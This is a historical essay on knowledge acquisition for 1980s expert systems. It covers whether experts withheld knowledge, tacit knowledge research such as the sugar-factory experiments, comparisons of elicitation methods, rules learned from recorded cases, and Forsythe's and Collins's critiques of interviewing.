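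Byrd (1992), in *Implementation and Use of Expert Systems in Organizations*, found that American knowledge engineers still considered knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in development. Despite the apparent disagreement, this may be the same difficulty that the other survey found, because "acquisition" usually included organising and encoding what the expert had said. Byrd also reported that the systems had not harmed their users, for instance by lowering job satisfaction. That is weak evidence about whether experts withheld knowledge, since the users were often not the people who had supplied the rules, and the knowledge engineers were judging the effects of their own work.

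Byrd's other studies had the same limitation. For *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management*, he surveyed 74 knowledge engineers, mainly about what helped a system succeed, why their organisations had built it, what it had achieved and which elicitation techniques they had used. For *Expert systems implementation* (1995), he interviewed 28 knowledge engineers by telephone about the kinds of systems they built, the users and the benefits. Neither study had unwilling experts among its main topics. If Byrd had asked about them directly, the engineers would have reported suspicions that only the experts could confirm.

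Company secrecy made the gap worse. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses in the mid-1980s and listed secrecy, weak commitment from managers, poor organisation, and fear of the technology and its cost among the things holding expert systems back. D'Agapeyeff later explained that British firms rarely wrote papers about their systems because they did not want to alert competitors. Firms that kept their successes private were even less likely to report that an employee had refused to cooperate.

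Direct observation and developers' reports show that many experts talked freely, mostly in projects that did not threaten them. The evidence is weaker for experts whom a company meant to replace, consisting mainly of advice and plausible argument. It does not show that withholding was rare among them, nor does the frequency of warnings about withholding show how often it happened.

### Why an interviewer could seldom prove it

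A reluctant expert rarely needs to refuse outright. He can miss meetings, give textbook answers, or state a general rule without its exceptions, all of which cooperative experts do too.

Partway through the telephone project, for example, the chief expert became unavailable and a senior technician took his place. Chan, who had been following the project for months, knew that the company had given the chief expert other work. A knowledge engineer who knew only that an expert kept cancelling could easily have suspected reluctance. An engineer could just as easily believe an unwilling expert who used a busy job as a respectable excuse.

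Textbook answers are harder to interpret. D'Agapeyeff noticed that newly recruited experts were sometimes tempted to put on a show of plausible expertise, though he said this soon wore off. Professionals are used to writing up decisions as if they had reached them by logical steps. He wrote that general practitioners with a full waiting room seem to jump to a diagnosis after considering very little and then check whether it fits the symptoms. He suspected that most experts work much the same way but may be reluctant at first to admit it.

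A doctor who knowingly hides this habit is withholding, but perhaps only to look careful. The same motive could affect a bank employee who handles the estates of people who have died. D'Agapeyeff's example was a law that reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would apply the limit exactly, but an expert might also reduce the formalities for an estate of £5,200, because the bank already had safeguards for sums of about that size. An employee who bends a legal limit has a good reason not to tell a stranger about it, whether or not the program threatens his job. He needs an assurance that nobody will punish him for being frank, and a promise of continued employment helps only if it covers what he admits.

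Missing exceptions do the most damage, because the rules can look complete and work well on ordinary cases. They are also the hardest omissions to blame on the expert. D'Agapeyeff recalled that late in one project, someone made a chance remark about "blue widgets". The knowledge engineer had never heard of them, although engineers repeatedly asked, "is that the complete list of transactions?" Experts also leave out general rules that seem too obvious to mention. In prototype tests, an expert faced with an unfamiliar combination of circumstances could produce, without apparent thought, a rule involving factors that were new to the engineer.

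Even in a cooperative project, some rules normally turn up late. To prove withholding, the engineer would have to show that the expert knew the rule when they first spoke, understood that the question called for it, and decided not to mention it. A case that the system gets wrong can show, at most, that the expert already knew the rule. The expert can always say he forgot, which will often be true.

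The telephone company's group sessions suggest that other experts could help expose an omission. But practices varied so much between the company's offices that the chief expert often could not declare one method standard, so a difference between two accounts did not show that either person was hiding something. Colleagues also share the motive to keep quiet if the program threatens everyone who does the job.

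### The remedies of the time

Knowledge engineers offered experts credit more readily than money. D'Agapeyeff described an informal "bargain" in which the engineer got part of the expert's knowledge, and the expert got an interesting experience and the standing of a full partner. This could reassure an expert who feared losing prestige, but it does less for one who fears losing a salary. Southern California Edison named a program after Thomas Kelly, but even public credit like this does not restore the bargaining power that comes from being the only person who knows. D'Agapeyeff's long experience suggests that the bargain worked well with volunteers, though he gives no comparison with experts who received less credit.

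Another common remedy was to show the expert a working prototype early. Vlaanderen expected this to hold the expert's interest and draw out improvements. British Petroleum often used a prototype to recruit experts as well. Its staff asked for some sample cases, had a program infer a few rules from them, then discussed and changed the rules with the expert within minutes. D'Agapeyeff said this was meant to draw experts in "before [they have] a chance to worry about the difficulties".

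A convincing prototype may overcome an expert's doubts about whether the method works, but it could worsen doubts about the expert's own future, since it shows that the threat is real. Early prototypes could also damage a good relationship. The law professor in Vancouver built two systems with the same knowledge engineer. They discovered the proper structure of the first only after the engineer had written the program, and the engineer's reluctance to redo so much work caused friction. For the second system, they settled the structure first.

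Vlaanderen also favoured letting experts enter knowledge directly, without a knowledge engineer. She called it "common knowledge" that this made them less reluctant, but cited no test. She reasoned that experts who enter knowledge themselves see the result and feel like its builder, whereas in an interview they give knowledge away without knowing whether the engineer can build something good from it. She added that the program's responses may give experts the impression that it understands, and compared this to ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program that many people found easy to talk to although it understood nothing.

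Direct entry was practical when the program suited its users. Nwana and colleagues say that physicians never adopted TEIRESIAS, largely because they would have had to understand how expert systems work. A later program, OPAL, let cancer specialists describe treatment plans by filling in forms and drawing flowcharts on a screen, and specialists with little computing experience used it successfully. The system they were supplying advised doctors who cared for cancer patients, so their success shows that direct entry can remove a technical obstacle, but not that a threatened expert would type in what he would not tell an interviewer. If anything, he could leave out an exception more comfortably with nobody there to ask about it.

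A job guarantee is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses the fear of dismissal. Unlike credit and prototypes, it can fail after the expert's rules are in the program and cannot be taken back. The company can reorganise, change managers or decide two years later that the guarantee has expired. An expert who understands this will trust the promise less, and may reasonably prefer to hand over knowledge gradually or keep a share in the system's later earnings. The guarantee is the most logical remedy for displacement but one of the least tested. None of the developers' accounts describes a company that guaranteed some experts' jobs and compared what they supplied with what other experts supplied.

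If persuasion failed, the engineer could choose another expert. D'Agapeyeff preferred a committed second-rank expert to an unwilling first-rank one. Sometimes a junior member of the same department drafted the initial rules. The engineer could also rely less on any one person. In the wastewater project, about half the knowledge came from published works, a quarter from the chief expert and a quarter from three plant operators.

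Replacing an expert who declines lets a project continue, but the substitute may not know what the first expert was holding back. For example, at Britain's National Coal Board, people with long experience of conditions underground went to extreme lengths to keep dirt out of a machine's control units while looking for a fault, because opening a unit could mean taking an entire coal cutter out of the mine for cleaning. An expert at head office might know the machine thoroughly but not appreciate this. Substitution also hides the original problem, because nothing in the finished system shows that someone declined.

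### Slow working on the shop floor

Factories provide much better evidence that workers conceal what they can do. In his 1903 book *Shop management*, the American engineer Frederick Taylor described "soldiering", the deliberate slow working he had seen in machine shops. He distinguished soldiering that came from a natural tendency to take things easy from a more calculated kind, aimed at "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done".

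Whether workers gained by holding knowledge back depended on how employers set pay. Under piecework, a worker earns a fixed price for each item. If he works faster and earns much more than usual, the employer may decide that the price is too high and cut it. The worker then has to keep up the faster pace to earn what he earned before. Workers who had been through this learned to hide how quickly they could finish a job, and put pressure on anyone who might reveal it.

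Taylor also told of a twelve-year-old golf caddie teaching a new boy to walk slowly. The caddie explained that they were paid by the hour and that the other boys would beat him up if he went too fast. Taylor did not think this very serious, because the golfer could see what was going on. The machine shop was different because the employer did not know how long the work should take.

According to Locke (1982), managers before Taylor had no objective way to find out how long a job should take, and most relied on past experience. Slow working had distorted that experience. Taylor divided a job into its separate motions, removed the wasted ones and timed the rest. This gave the employer an estimate that did not depend on the worker's word, although a worker who knows he is being timed can still slow down. Taylor made his living advising companies on such methods, so he had an interest in making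 the problem look large.

Donald Roy had no such interest and was much closer to the workers. As a graduate student in sociology, he took a job in 1944 as a drill operator in a machine shop and stayed for most of a year. He wrote down each day's output, events and conversations without telling the managers or the other operators that he was studying them. His 1952 article on the shop, "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop", appears in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, a French collection of his work.

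The operators received a basic 85 cents an hour even when their piecework earned less. On well-priced jobs they could earn far more, but they kept what they reported to about $1.25 an hour because they expected the company to retime the job and cut its price if they went higher. An operator who could work at a rate of $2 an hour would reach the day's limit of $10 in five hours and could idle for the other three hours of the shift. On badly priced jobs, operators slowed down because even hard work would earn them little or nothing above the basic rate. Roy, who did both himself, used his own records to calculate the lost time and concluded that the group was restricting output every day, in more ways than earlier researchers had recognised.

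Roy could establish how much work operators held back and why, but a knowledge engineer could not do the same for an expert's knowledge. Roy knew how fast he could work and could compare that with what he reported. He knew why he stopped, and he heard other operators give the same reason when no manager was listening. The lost work could be counted in hours and pieces, whereas an interviewer cannot count missing rules without knowing how many there should have been.

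Roy's study of one shop shows that ordinary workers will conceal what they can do, skilfully and for a long time, when they expect their employer to use the information against them, but it gives no estimate of how many experts did the same. The operators Roy studied faced the same choice every day and watched one another's output. An expert usually spoke to a knowledge engineer alone, for a few months, about a system whose effects nobody could yet predict. Some experts were also flattered to be asked, unlike machine operators who were being timed.

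A comparable study of expert systems would have needed someone to learn the experts' job and work beside them. At American Express, for example, a researcher could have spent a year as a credit authorizer, then compared the rules colleagues gave the knowledge engineers with those they taught a newcomer.

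## What experts could not put into words

A researcher who worked beside American Express's authorizers might have caught some of them hiding rules, but she would also have seen differences between what they did and what they said that had nothing to do with hiding. The best-known explanation for such differences comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a face they know from a thousand others, but usually can't say how they recognise it.

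Polanyi argued from familiar examples, which do not show how much of their knowledge doctors and engineers cannot put into words. Psychologists began to measure this in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with volunteers who had no reason to hold anything back.

### When people can report their own thinking

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

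Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. For a knowledge engineer, a plausible but wrong explanation can be worse than "I don't know", because it goes into the program as a rule instead of leaving a visible gap. In *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide to questioning experts, Shadbolt writes that experts commonly give a perfectly good decision followed by a spurious justification.

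Choosing between identical stockings takes no expertise, and Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have used the study to test the wrong thing, because introspection should give people access to the process of deciding, not to the causes of that process. Even if this defence of introspection is right, it is little help to a knowledge engineer, who needs to know which features of a case lead to which conclusion.

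Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that accuracy depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their account, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report intermediate results such as 315, but someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly and has no intermediate steps to report.

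People's reports of their thinking are fairly reliable when they think aloud during a task or describe one short task immediately after finishing it. Reports get worse when the researcher waits, asks about many cases at once, or asks for reasons that the person never had in mind. People then infer an answer instead of remembering one.

Both sides drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to find several ways of tying them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Slightly fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning.

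Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people cannot observe how they solve problems. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step had reported the hint, while people who described it as arriving in a single step had not. On this reading, people could report the hint if they had held it in mind long enough.

The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because neither side gives an interviewer much reason to trust the answer to "How do you usually decide?" Ericsson and Simon do give a reason to trust what an expert says while thinking aloud about a real case. Their account also fits Davis's claim that experts find it easier to correct one wrong conclusion than to say what they know in general.

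### The paradox of expertise

The same account explains why the best performer may be a poor informant. As people practise a task, they come to carry out its steps faster, typically about ten times as fast according to Ericsson and Simon, and stop holding the result of each step in short-term memory. The two psychologists compared this to compiling a computer program, which means translating it in advance so that the machine doesn't have to interpret each line as it runs. The compiled program runs faster, but its intermediate results are no longer available to inspect.

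The practice that makes people good at a task also makes it harder for them to say how they do it. Builders of expert systems called this the paradox of expertise. By the end of the 1980s, the idea was familiar enough that Spangler, Ray and Hamaker (1989) examined it in *Knowledge acquisition for expert system development*, published in a journal on computing in agriculture.

Dean and Martin tested the mechanism on a small scale in an experiment cited by Ericsson and Simon. People first studied lists that supplied links between items, then learned a final list that paired those items. Most could say afterwards that they had used such a link, but a group that practised the final list ten more times reported links significantly less often. The extra practice reduced what people could report without giving them any reason to be less frank, though ten rounds are very different from ten years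 in a job.

Shadbolt reproduces a recording of a geologist thinking aloud while identifying a rock. The geologist noted coarse grains and big crystals, and almost at once named the rock as Shap granite, a common teaching specimen, explaining, "I know it just because everybody's seen SHAP GRANITE". The geologist then gave a longer description of pink feldspar, clear quartz and small black flakes of mica. An engineer could easily turn that description into a rule for identifying granite, and the rule might work. But the rule would record how the geologist justified the answer, because most of the evidence in the description came after the geologist had recognised the rock.

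The paradox is a reason to interview less experienced people too, because a trainee may still be working through steps that an expert no longer notices. But experts may have learned to do without some of those steps.

### The sugar factory

An automatic step may once have been conscious, but people may also pick up a skill without ever putting it into words. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, investigated this with computer simulations, the best known of which is a sugar factory. In each round, the participant chooses a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, and the computer shows how much sugar the factory has produced, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. The aim is to keep output at 9,000 tons. Participants do not see the equation behind the simulation, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations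 between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give in this form:

new output = 2 × workforce − previous output

The workforce is measured in hundreds and the output in thousands of tons. The program also adds noise, so on about two thirds of rounds the output is 1,000 tons higher or lower than the equation predicts.

Suppose the factory has 600 workers and has just produced 6,000 tons. The target is 9,000 tons, half as much again, so a newcomer might increase the workforce by half, to 900. But 900 workers give 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons before noise. If the newcomer then keeps 900 workers, output drops back to 6,000 tons (2 × 9 − 12 = 6). Hiring 700 or 800 workers in the first round would have given 8,000 or 10,000 tons, and the researchers counted both as on target. The task only requires choosing a workforce halfway between the last output and the target, with all three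 measured on the equation's scale of 1 to 12.

Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction improved control only when participants also had to think aloud as they worked, and thinking aloud without instruction had no effect on either measure. A knowledge engineer who tests people with questions may therefore underestimate what a skilled operator can do, or overestimate someone who has learned the right answers but cannot run the factory.

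Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better were significantly worse at answering the questions, which looked like strong evidence for two separate kinds of learning. Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, offered a simpler explanation. The questions covered the whole range of situations. Good controllers keep output near the target, so they see only a small part of that range, while poor controllers' output varies widely, so they learn what happens in much more of it.

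In Buchner and colleagues' first experiment, 38 people at the University of Bonn had two blocks of 30 rounds. They were on target in about eight rounds of the first block and nine of the second. They then got about five of 12 questions right, where any answer within 1,000 tons of the true one counted as correct. Guessing would have given about three. Across two experiments, the researchers found that people with better control had seen fewer situations, and that people who had seen fewer situations answered fewer questions correctly. They had predicted this pattern, but it held only under certain conditions.

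This weakens the case that good controllers knew a great deal they could not express, because some of the questionnaire asked about things they had never learned. A plant operator who has kept a furnace steady for 20 years may similarly have no idea what happens at twice the normal pressure, and an interviewer should not record that as tacit knowledge. The explanation accounts less well for the effect of instruction, which let people answer questions about the factory without helping them to run it. The people tested were also beginners with about an hour of practice, and Buchner and colleagues expected that someone with long experience might eventually work out the rule and do well on both tests.

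### Comparing ways of asking

If the right question can recover a step that an expert no longer notices, the choice of method should matter. Knowledge engineers had several methods besides the ordinary interview, and Shadbolt describes the strengths and weaknesses of each.

| Method | What the expert does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers set questions about each rule, such as when it does not apply | Gives orderly material that an engineer can quickly turn into rules | Misses whatever the expert cannot verbalise |
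| Thinking aloud | Comments while solving a real problem | Shows when and how the expert uses knowledge | Tires the expert and covers few problems |
| Critical decision method | Recounts one real incident, then goes back over what they noticed and what else they could have done | Suits fast-moving work such as firefighting | Experts sometimes merge similar incidents in memory |
| Card sorting | Sorts named concepts into piles, in a different way each time | Can reveal distinctions the expert had never spelled out | Experts may oversimplify or mix up their criteria |
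| Laddering | Builds a diagram of categories and examples with the engineer | Shows how concepts relate to one another | The same answers can support several different diagrams |

In one of Shadbolt's examples, a geologist sorted cards for 18 igneous rocks seven times, by properties such as grain size, colour and density. Together the seven sorts distinguished all the rocks except dunite, lherzolite and peridotite, which went into the same pile every time. The engineer could therefore see where to ask another question.

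In a 1987 article in *AI Magazine*, the psychologist Robert Hoffman proposed comparing methods of eliciting expert knowledge by the number of new and useful statements they produced per minute of total effort, including preparation and analysis. In his own work with experts, unstructured interviews did poorly. He got more from difficult cases and from tasks that restricted the expert's information or time.

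Mike Burton and Nigel Shadbolt compared four of the methods in a series of experiments, using tasks such as identifying rocks. Thinking aloud was slow and yielded relatively little for the effort. Experts tended to distrust card sorting and often felt they were doing badly at it, but according to Shadbolt, unfamiliar methods like this one yielded as much knowledge as the familiar ones, and sometimes more.

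The poor result for thinking aloud is compatible with Ericsson and Simon's work. They asked whether a report is accurate, while Burton and Shadbolt counted how much usable knowledge an hour produced, and a few accurate reports may cover very little of a field. Shadbolt adds that talking can spoil a performance. Drivers, for example, drive worse when they try to monitor their speed, gear and steering all at once. Ericsson and Simon thought that simply voicing one's thoughts did no harm beyond slowing people down a little, but they would also expect these drivers to do worse, because the drivers are attending to things they would normally ignore.

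*An empirical study on the knowledge acquisition process for expert systems*, a thesis at Texas Tech University, compared interviews, thinking aloud and concept mapping as ways to elicit knowledge. Nine librarians and six pilots each worked with three graduate students, using the three methods in turn. The method affected how long the work took but made no measurable difference to the quality of the knowledge base, which depended more on the individual expert and the student asking the questions. With only 15 experts and inexperienced interviewers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between methods.

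Surgery allows a more exact comparison because researchers can list the steps of an operation and count the ones a surgeon leaves out when describing it. They use cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for asking experts what they do, notice and decide at each point. Militello (2026) describes how a simplified set of these methods, published in 1998, has spread to many fields because people without a background in psychology can use it.

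*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts left out on average 14 of the 27 actions, 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge and between three and four of the five decisions. In interviews afterwards, they mentioned 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 when prompted.

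These surgeons were teaching, so they had good reason to be complete. It is therefore normal for an expert's first account to omit half the steps, and a knowledge engineer cannot take the omission as a sign of withholding. Prompting recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps. The other 15 were not necessarily tacit, since the reference list relied on interviews with surgeons, and someone had presumably described each step. Questioning several experts could recover more of them, but a list made from interviews cannot include anything that no surgeon was able to describe.

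*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* also found that experts had trouble describing decisions. In the study, ten trauma surgeons described how to perform an emergency shunt. Four worked from memory alone and omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. Five others had visual aids and surgical instruments available, and those who used them heavily gave fuller accounts. The remaining surgeon, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis and gave a significantly more accurate and complete account than surgeons who described the procedure unaided. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one surgeon, who may simply have been good at explaining things.

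Recordings can also prompt an expert's memory. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) used video clips of heart bypass operations in interviews with nine experts, and collected 137 distinct mental processes from the surgeons, anaesthetists and operators of the heart-lung machine. The study had no comparison group without video, so it is unclear how many of these the clips brought out.

### Learning from what experts decided

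A program can also infer rules from recorded cases, as META-DENDRAL did. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared this method with ordinary elicitation in a 1980 study of soybean diseases at the University of Illinois. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose disease. A learning program produced the other from a few hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed.

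In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues reported how both sets of rules performed on 340 cases. The learned rules put the correct disease first in 97.6 percent of cases, against 71.8 percent for the stated rules. The correct disease appeared somewhere on the program's short list in 100 percent of cases with the learned rules and 96.9 percent with the stated rules. So the pathologists had conveyed which signs went with which disease, but their rules were much worse than the learned ones at choosing between the last two or three candidates.

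Some of that weakness came from how the researchers turned the descriptions into numbers. In one example, a plant had mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. The pathologists' rules associated this with powdery mildew, and mildew on the lower surface with downy mildew. But the rule for downy mildew had seven main conditions, and the program averaged them, so failing this one lowered the disease's main score by only a seventh. Powdery mildew came first with 0.90, but downy mildew stayed on the list with 0.79, although a pathologist might have ruled it out immediately.

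There are other reasons not to attribute the whole difference in accuracy to tacit knowledge. Marion Edwards, who re-examined the study in 1990 and 1991, could not reproduce the published results for the stated rules, even for a simple rule, possibly because the public data differed from the original. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passes on her note about a stated rule that seemed to be the wrong way round. The rule linked a root disease to below-normal rainfall, but all ten plants with that disease in the public data came from places with above-normal rainfall. Either the expert made a slip or someone wrote the condition down backwards.

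Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, pointed out that the learning program, too, started with knowledge from experts, so the study had not really compared learning with elicitation. They ran a cleaner test in which business students graded up to 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, using four ratings such as teaching method and attitude to students. The students then wrote rules to explain their own grades. Most finished the grading in less than 20 minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules, and only 14 of the 39 participants completed both tasks to their satisfaction.

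For each of the 14 students, the researchers trained several models on 70 percent of the grades and used them to predict the rest. The students' own rules typically missed by about 1.1 grades. A small neural network missed by about 0.6 and beat the rules for every student. Even regression, which gives each rating a fixed weight, beat the rules for 13 of them.

The students had no reason to hide how they graded imaginary lecturers, so withholding probably does not explain the gap. But Ben-David and Mandel noted that they had treated each student's first set of rules as final, whereas an engineer would show an expert the wrong predictions and ask for corrections. Doing so might have closed part of the gap. The students were also not experts, although they had rated real lecturers before.

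In some tasks, a simple model of a person's past decisions is more accurate than the person. The best-known demonstration is Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study of 29 clinicians who had judged, from personality questionnaire scores alone, whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted formula to each clinician's judgements, then compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians.

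The usual explanation is that a formula applies the same weights every time, while people get tired or distracted and treat similar cases differently. If so, the formula has kept the consistent part of the clinician's judgement and dropped some of the errors, rather than uncovering a hidden skill. It will also keep any mistake the clinician makes consistently. Any system that learns from records of skilled work, including recorded customer-support conversations, has the same risk.

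Better questioning recovered steps and decisions that experts had left out, such as those missing from the surgeons' accounts. The knowledge that could be recovered only from observed decisions was mostly about how to weigh several signs against one another. Pathologists could name the signs of a disease and students could name what they valued in a lecturer, but models that learned from their decisions weighed those factors better than their stated rules did. The sugar factory experiment suggests that some knowledge of how to act is also hard to put into words, since people got better at running the factory without getting better at describing it.

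Observation still depended on someone first asking the right questions. The soybean program could learn only from the characteristics its designers chose to record, and they chose ones that a grower could identify without a microscope. If a pathologist had relied on a sign they left out, it would have been missing from the diagnosed cases, and the program could not have learned to use it.

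## How interviews changed the knowledge they recorded

The designers of the soybean program chose which signs of disease to record before they collected any cases. Knowledge engineers who interviewed experts made similar choices about whom to ask, what counted as an answer and how to write it down. Any of these choices could make the record differ from the expert's actual work, even when the expert was willing and articulate.

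### Forsythe among the engineers

To study these decisions, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe worked in several expert systems laboratories from the mid-1980s, watching the engineers and asking them about their jobs. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) introduced the project and gave examples of mistakes in how engineers conducted interviews and thought about knowledge. Her co-author, Bruce Buchanan, was one of DENDRAL's developers, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

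Forsythe noticed that the engineers counted solving problems and writing programs as "work". When they described what they did, they tended to leave out meetings, e-mail and keeping the computers running, though these took up a good part of the day. In her article *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she argued that they studied experts just as selectively. They asked experts how they reasoned but seldom watched them work.

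Suppose an engineer asks a hospital specialist how she chooses an antibiotic. She will probably talk about organisms and drugs. She may not mention that she phones the laboratory to ask whether a sample looked contaminated, checks that the patient actually received yesterday's dose, or feels for a stiff neck herself. These steps don't come up because neither she nor the engineer thinks of them as part of her expertise, not because she is hiding them.

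Forsythe linked these omissions to what engineers called the "knowledge cliff", the tendency of expert systems to do well on familiar problems and then fail abruptly on slightly different ones. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their unspoken assumptions were also to blame for leaving systematic gaps in the knowledge base. This is plausible but hard to confirm from fieldwork alone. Any program with limited knowledge will fail somewhere, and she had no comparable systems whose builders had watched experts at work.

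Another of her articles from 1993 compared the engineers' idea of knowledge with that of social scientists. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Daniel Roy, summarises the comparison. The engineers thought the nature of knowledge was obvious. Experts had it and novices lacked it, it was in the expert's head, it worked much like formal rules, and it applied everywhere. Social scientists thought that much of it depended on local circumstances and on how an organisation arranged its work. The engineers' view made their method look reasonable, because if one expert has all the knowledge and can state it, there is little reason to visit the workplace or interview a second person.

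The sociologist James Fleck responded to Forsythe in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she published a reply. Both pieces appear in Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection published after her death in 1997. Her account is most open to challenge on how many engineers it fits and whether their beliefs caused the trouble.

Some engineers did not hold the view Forsythe described. D'Agapeyeff, of the software company Expertech, wrote in 1988 that printed accounts of how people solve problems can be "mere post hoc rationalizations", and that the know-how people really use may never have appeared in print. He had reached one of the social scientists' main conclusions through commercial practice. Forsythe's evidence is strong for the laboratories she knew but much weaker for the industry as a whole.

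Daniel Roy argued that the software was more to blame than the engineers' philosophy, because someone who must deliver formal rules will come to treat knowledge as formal rules. He pointed out that other researchers in artificial intelligence, including Randall Davis, the designer of TEIRESIAS, had written openly about how any way of representing knowledge leaves things out. If Roy is right, teaching engineers some anthropology would achieve little until they had a better format for recording what they learned. But a better format would not have led engineers to visit the workplace, so his argument explains why the rules were narrow better than it explains why engineers chose interviews.

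### The crystal grower and the user

The sociologist Harry Collins approached the same problem by trying to acquire expertise himself. In the early 1970s he had studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that nobody had built a working one from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

In the 1980s Collins and Green worked with Draper, an expert in growing semiconductor crystals, on an expert system for the craft. One common way to grow such a crystal is to touch a small seed crystal to the surface of the molten material and draw it slowly upwards, so that the melt solidifies onto it. A rule can specify the temperature and the pulling speed. Describing how the melt looks when it is ready, or how the edge of the crystal looks just before it goes wrong, is much harder. Growers learn to recognise these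 signs by standing at the furnace with someone who can point them out.

Collins compared expertise to chicken soup with dumplings. The dumplings are the facts and rules that an expert can state, and the soup is everything else the expert knows. A knowledge engineer strains out the soup and keeps the dumplings. The system may still work, because the person using it brings their own unstated knowledge.

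Collins's simplest illustration of this was the pocket calculator. Someone who is 69 inches tall multiplies by 2.54 to get their height in centimetres, and the display shows 175.26. Nobody would give their height as 175.26 centimetres, since people shrink by more than a quarter of a centimetre during a day. The user rounds to 175 without thinking about it and credits the calculator with the answer. Collins argued that users of expert systems do the same on a larger scale. They recognise which question applies, interpret vague words, and ignore advice that makes no sense. An experienced crystal grower could therefore get good results from rules that would be useless to a beginner.

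This makes it hard for an expert to fully test a program meant for novices. The wastewater program that Chan and Benbasat described was partly for students and for municipal engineers who did not know the field. The chief expert, an authority on designing treatment plants, tested it by taking it home at weekends and playing the user. He could check whether the important variables were there, but he would have had trouble noticing an instruction that only made sense to someone who already understood treatment plants.

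The telephone company's testers had the same difficulty. An experienced technician tried the prototype and judged that it had all the rules it needed for the part of the job it covered. The chief expert then found a mistake in the logic, some non-standard abbreviations and two missing fields. An expert could see faults like these, but only the consultant helping with the programming, who did not know the job, complained that users would find the line of reasoning hard to follow.

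Expert systems can still be useful if Collins is right, because a program for experienced people can safely leave out what they all know, just as a recipe need not explain how to boil water. But his argument does mean that a successful test shows only that the program and the person using it together had enough knowledge. Collins's example, crystal growing, favours his argument because it depends heavily on visual judgement and manual skill. PUFF worked from measurements that a machine had already turned into numbers, so its users had much less knowledge to supply.

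### Five sources of distortion

In *First generation expert systems*, a review of the methods then in use, Neale (1988) complained that builders had poorly documented the techniques they used to get their rules. *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, an editorial in the same issue, praised the review's coverage but pointed out that researchers still did not know how engineers used these ideas in practice.

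This makes the three Vancouver projects unusually useful, but they may understate how badly an interview could go, because all three produced working systems. Chan and Benbasat also followed two other projects, whose developers kept extremely informative diaries, but left both out of the article because the developers abandoned the systems halfway.

The first source of distortion is the official or textbook method. Neale thought builders tended to give too much weight to textbooks and to experts' own claims about how they solve problems. The wastewater engineer drew diagrams from published manuals before he consulted any plant operators. The diagrams often did not match what happened at real plants. For one process, he showed the operators three methods from three schools of thought and asked which they used. They picked the one he considered the simplest, and the chief expert changed the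 diagram to match.

If the engineer had relied only on the books, the program might have recommended methods that these operators did not use. But his interviews were a less reliable correction than they look. He spoke to the operators briefly by telephone and gave them a choice of three published methods. An operator who used a fourth, or who switched methods according to the smell of the tank, had no obvious way to say so. The engineer recorded what operators said they did, and nobody went to the plants to check.

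The experts at the telephone company also worked from documents. They read aloud from two manuals, written in 1981 and 1986, and suggested changes as they went. This is an efficient way to find outdated steps but a poor way to find steps missing from both manuals, because nothing on the page prompts anyone to mention them.

Experts also supply reasons after they have made a decision. Laboratory studies had shown this with ordinary choices, and in 1983 the psychologist Paul Johnson described a case from medicine. He had found that what a physician taught his students about diagnosis did not match what the physician did in the clinic. When Johnson raised this, the physician readily agreed. He said he did not know how he made a diagnosis, but he had to teach something, so he made up plausible methods and hoped that students could turn them into ones that worked.

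A knowledge engineer would have found this man an excellent source because he was experienced, cooperative and used to explaining himself. The engineer would have written his explanations into the program as rules, and only a comparison with his cases would have shown that he did not follow those rules.

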